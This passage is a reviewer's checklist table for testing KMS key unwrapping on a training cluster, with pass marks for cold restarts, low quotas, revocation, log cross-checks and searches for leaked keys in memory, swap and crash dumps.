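The reviewer records the date, the cluster size, the region and its quota, and the versions of the loader and host software, then fills in the last two columns. A change to anything but the date is a reason to rerun the affected tests.

| Check | Pass mark in the running example | Measured | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Cold restart:** successful unwraps | 4,096 | | |
| Refused requests | 0 | | |
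| Time from the last host's start to the last key | Under 5 seconds | | |
| **2. Low quota (100 a second):** time to the last key | Under 82 seconds, twice the minimum | | |
| Hosts that gave up | 0 | | |
| Refusals raised an alarm | Yes | | |
| **3. Revocation:** last decryption on any host | Under 90 seconds after the change | | |
| KMS unreachable: last decryption on each host | 59 to 60 minutes after the block | | |
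| Time to move healthy hosts to a new root key | Under 40 minutes | | |
| **4. Logs:** hosts that read files without an unwrap | 0 | | |
| Hosts that unwrapped a key without reading files | Only the planted one | | |
| **5. Key search:** test keys found during the load | Yes, or the search is invalid | | |
| Test keys in a training host's memory a minute after the load | 0 | | |
| Test keys in swap or crash dumps | 0 | | |
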